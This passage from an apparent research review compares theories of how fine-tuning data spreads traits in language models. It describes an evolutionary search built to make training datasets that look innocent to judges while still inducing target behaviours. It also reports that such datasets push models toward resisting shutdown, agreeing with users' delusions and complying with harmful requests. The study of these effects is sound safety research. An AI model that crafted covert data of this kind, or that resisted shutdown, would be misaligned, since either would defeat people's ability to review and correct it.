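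fitness = *b*⁰·⁸ × *e*⁰·²

Here *e* is the average elicitation score and *b* is how innocent the data looks. Three judges contribute to *b*, and the lowest of their scores counts most. One judge knows the target behaviour and rates how unlikely the data is to cause it. Another guesses ten side effects, then learns the target and rates how surprising it is. The third rates naturalness. A description with *b* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.04 has a fitness of 0.50. Raising *e* to 0.20 would increase the fitness to 0.70, but if *b* then fell to 0.5, the fitness would drop to 0.42, so an effective dataset that looks suspicious scores lower than a weak one that looks innocent.

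The 200 descriptions evolve in four separate groups of 50. In each generation, the three fittest in each group survive, and edited copies of good descriptions replace the other 47. The team ran 40 generations for each of the eight behaviours, fine-tuning on about 190,000 datasets.

In early runs on the 19th-century behaviour, the model that edited the descriptions rewrote them freely, and a new description's fitness barely correlated with the fitness of the description it came from (0.03). Asking for small edits raised the correlation to 0.24. It rose to 0.36 when the team also told the model not to justify its edits with a theory of how training works and not to add content typical of the target behaviour. The team introduced these two instructions together, so it's unclear which one helped, but the model's theories evidently weren't essential to the search.

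Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite real training examples. In "phantom transfer", a teacher model is told to hold the trait and then answers ordinary requests, and filters remove any reply that hints at the trait. The fourth method, logit-linear selection, produced only one dataset per behaviour, and half of those failed the final checks. For these checks, the team rescored all 9,119 candidates with stronger judges that had not been used in the search, and 72% passed.

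The search used only one small model, so the datasets' effects might depend on that model's quirks. To check, the team trained five other Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. Overall, 72% of the datasets increased their target behaviour in all five models, as did 85% of the 19th-century datasets.

Datasets transferred more often when the models reading them guessed the side effect. When all three OpenAI models guessed it, 84% of the datasets produced the side effect in all five other models, compared with 53% when none did. The datasets with guessed side effects may contain clues that any model can use, as the inferred-speaker view would suggest, while some of the others may depend more on one model's parameters, as subliminal learning does. But 53% is high for effects that depend on one model's parameters, since the number sequences that transmit a love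 of cats rarely work on a different model at all.

### What the 19th-century datasets contain

The team kept the era behaviour from the first release in a follow-up, DSSE-1.1, which has 6,915 datasets for 18 behaviours. The test for the era behaviour has 81 prompts. Nine ask what year it is, and the rest ask about the present in other ways, such as whether the model is a chatbot, how to keep food from spoiling or what the newest way to capture a portrait is.

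The judge gives full marks only to an answer that clearly sounds like a 19th-century speaker. It gives 0.5 to a coherent speaker from another past era, such as the 1920s, and 0.2 to an answer with some period flavour. Qwen3-1.7B scored zero before fine-tuning, so a dataset could qualify for the first release with only three of 81 answers scoring above zero.

One qualifying dataset that all three OpenAI models misjudged consists of ordinary household advice. Its first five exchanges are about a monstera with yellow leaves, a stripped screw, a puppy that chews furniture, an emergency fund and packing for a trip. The replies are short and modern, and one recommends a high-yield savings account. After training on it, the model gave six answers that scored above zero, none of them clearly from the 19th century. In one, the model lived in the 1950s but still had a lot of old-fashioned gadgets.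 In another, the year was around 1892 and the Great Fire of London had happened then (it happened in 1666).

A model that inferred a speaker from this data should have inferred a modern one. These answers look more like those of a small model that has learned to reply briefly and directly, and so makes up a date where it would previously have given a standard reply about being an AI. The effect is also tiny, as the average elicitation score among the era datasets from the evolutionary search was at most 0.04 out of 1. Fine-tuning on bird names gave GPT-4.1 a much more recognisable 19th-century persona, so these datasets don't amount to hundreds of repetitions of that result.

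### Side effects come in bundles

Ye and colleagues also checked whether datasets cause behaviours other than the one the search was looking for. They took 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1, 30 for each behaviour, trained a new model on each dataset and ran all 18 tests on it. They counted a behaviour only if it rose well above its level in 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data.

About a third of the datasets failed to reproduce their own target behaviour under this rule. Of those that did, 96% caused at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Resistance to shutdown (71%), agreement with users' delusions (68%) and support for racing ahead with AI (56%) each appeared with most of the datasets, whatever their target. Excluding these three behaviours, the average was 2.2.

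Data that induces the 19th-century behaviour therefore probably increases harmful behaviours too. Ye and colleagues don't discuss the 19th-century datasets separately, but a smaller check covered 64 datasets from the first release, including eight of these. All 64 caused at least one behaviour besides their target.

This doesn't clearly support the bad-traits view, because the same pattern includes datasets that target a preference for academic careers, which isn't a vice. The team suggests a simpler explanation for the resistance to shutdown. A chatbot normally answers questions about being switched off with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to engage with them. This explanation involves a loss of restraint and doesn't require vices to be linked.

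### Guessing the side effect from the data

To see whether people could predict the effects, the team recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and kept the 21 who passed an attention check. Each read eight real datasets and chose from the eight behaviours. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. On the same 64 datasets, a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%.

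Random guessing does so well because the team counted any behaviour that a dataset causes as a correct answer. If only the target behaviour counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The stricter score is more informative, because one answer accounts for much of the model's 86%. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target, its answer was usually resistance to shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets cause. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. The task was also unusually hard because the search had favoured datasets that mislead readers, so the study can't show how predictable side effects are in ordinary fine-tuning data.

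### Forecasting how traits move together

In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues tested forecasts of spillover, their term for how far raising one of 24 traits moves the others. They raised traits by four methods: a system prompt that asks for the trait, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait.

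A forecast does well here if it ranks the pairs of traits in the right order, from the largest increase to the largest decrease. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relation. These are the results for spillover from fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
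| The model's average change when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with or without a theory | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

The best forecasts come from running a similar experiment, which requires no theory of why traits change together. A forecast based on the model's average change on other traits doesn't account for which trait the new data teaches, yet it is much better than Claude's forecast. Putting eight examples in the prompt gave a good forecast for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but a poor one for the finished assistant (0.16).

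Claude's forecasts are the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of the views. Hunter and colleagues told Claude to assume a different theory in each condition. In one, fine-tuning shifts the assistant's persona along a few directions learned in pretraining. In another, it mainly teaches surface style, such as warmth, hedging or length. In a third, traits are directions in the activations, and a trait spreads to others with nearby directions. None of these clearly did better than letting Claude choose its own approach. The results therefore don't favor the inferred-speaker view, but they are weak evidence, because Claude worked from the tests and their scoring instructions, and a forecaster told to use one theory may still rely on its own judgment.

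The forecast from human psychology is closer to the bad-traits view, since it assumes that dark traits rise together. It predicted that training a model to be narcissistic, power-seeking or acquisitive would make it more spiteful, but spite barely increased. Training for spite did make models seek more power and comply with more harmful requests. If vices formed one cluster, the effect should have run in both directions.

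Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". Their main objection is that the training method affects spillover more than it should if a trait simply brought its usual character with it. When they taught the same trait by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, the two patterns of spillover correlated at only 0.42. A supporter could reply that the methods supply different evidence about the speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the fine-tuning examples, so they contain traces of its manner, whereas in reinforcement learning the model being trained learns from its own answers.

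### A forecast that needs no speaker

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast side effects directly from activations. They run the training data through the model before fine-tuning and average the activations at the last token of each example. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If its answers change, they expect training to change them in the same way.

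The method was tested on datasets with a hidden preference, in which neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could find anything unusual. Before training, Qwen3-14B named the panda as its favourite animal 13.4% of the time. The method predicted that this would rise to 25.8%, and it rose to 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the method predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the rate rose to 98.4%. It also predicted that the preference for New York would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but it fell to 3.4%.

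The method can detect a preference that readers miss, but it can be badly wrong about the size or direction of the change. The researchers also tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which is impossible in a real forecast. Still, the successes support the data-similarity view, because the average contains no explicit guess about who wrote the data.

Other measures have narrower uses. Distance from the training prompts helps predict where a shift will appear but not what it will be. A few examples in a prompt can suggest the shift's direction. The persona distance that Zhao and colleagues measure before training helps predict whether a behaviour will stay within one system prompt. The linear relation in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* works quite well on models left out of the fit, but it requires training the model and testing it in the trained domain first.

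### Rival predictions for three new datasets

The views differ more clearly on particular datasets than on general principles. The table gives their predictions for three invented datasets. Nobody seems to have trained a model on any of them, so the brackets give the result of the nearest existing test.

| New dataset | Bad-traits view | Inferred-speaker view | Data-similarity view |
|---|---|---|---|
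| Neutral and era-marked: old names for chemicals, such as "oil of vitriol" | No change of era (failed with bird names) | Period answers on every subject, consistent with each other (partly held with bird names) | Period answers mainly where the model was least sure of the modern one (untested) |
| Neutral and unmarked: plain, present-day advice on house plants | Only the drift that any fine-tuning causes (failed for some datasets in DSSE-1.1) | Little change, since the usual assistant could have written it (failed for some datasets in DSSE-1.1) | A shift that depends on how the data moves the activations (partly held for hidden preferences) |
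| Harmful but justified: fake phishing emails that a company requests for staff training | Unclear, because a requested wrong may not count as a bad trait (no clear test) | No malice, however the test question is worded (held on standard questions, failed on classroom wording) | Harmful answers to questions that resemble the training requests (held in GPT-4.1, barely in GPT-4o) |

An experiment with old chemical names would mostly repeat the bird-name experiment, but it would have a better chance of separating the inferred-speaker and data-similarity views if researchers first recorded the original model's confidence in each modern answer. The house-plant advice is the hardest case for every view. The data-similarity view handles it best, but only because researchers can use it to measure the answer without explaining it.

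Inoculation prompting, a technique that Hunter and colleagues describe, provides related evidence on the phishing emails. Researchers rewrite the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behaviour, and this reduces emergent misalignment. The technique's inventors suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. That agrees with the inferred-speaker view, since an obliging assistant would also do what the user asks. But the work of Zhao and colleagues offers another explanation: an unusual prompt moves training away from the default persona and so keeps the behaviour local. If so, the behaviour should return when the prompt does, as it did with the classroom wording.

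### What a correct guess shows

A view can predict side effects correctly and still be wrong about their cause, just as Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets quite well with the Earth in the wrong place. Suppose someone reads the chemical names and correctly predicts that the model will give 19th-century answers. They may have imagined a Victorian chemist, or they may just associate "oil of vitriol" with gaslight and telegraphs. Even if they did imagine the chemist, the model could have reached the same answers by association.

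The study by Ye and colleagues hints at how strong models predict side effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the three OpenAI models on the phantom-transfer datasets, where a model told to hold the trait wrote the replies. Cheaper models did better on datasets from the evolutionary search and from reinforcement learning, which were not written by a model with the trait. We would expect this if Sol is good at recognising a speaker, but also if it is good at spotting faint patterns in the teacher's choice of words.

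Two tests could show whether a forecaster relies on the words in a dataset or on an idea of the speaker. The first would give it only an alphabetical list of the words in each dataset. If its accuracy barely fell, it couldn't have been relying much on an idea of the speaker. The second would keep the words but change the speaker, for example by having a museum curator in 2026 use the old chemical names to explain the labels on antique bottles. A forecaster that relies on the words should still predict that the fine-tuned model will mention telegraphs, while one that relies on an idea of the speaker should predict that it will sound like a modern curator. Fine-tuning a model on the curator's answers would then show which prediction was right.
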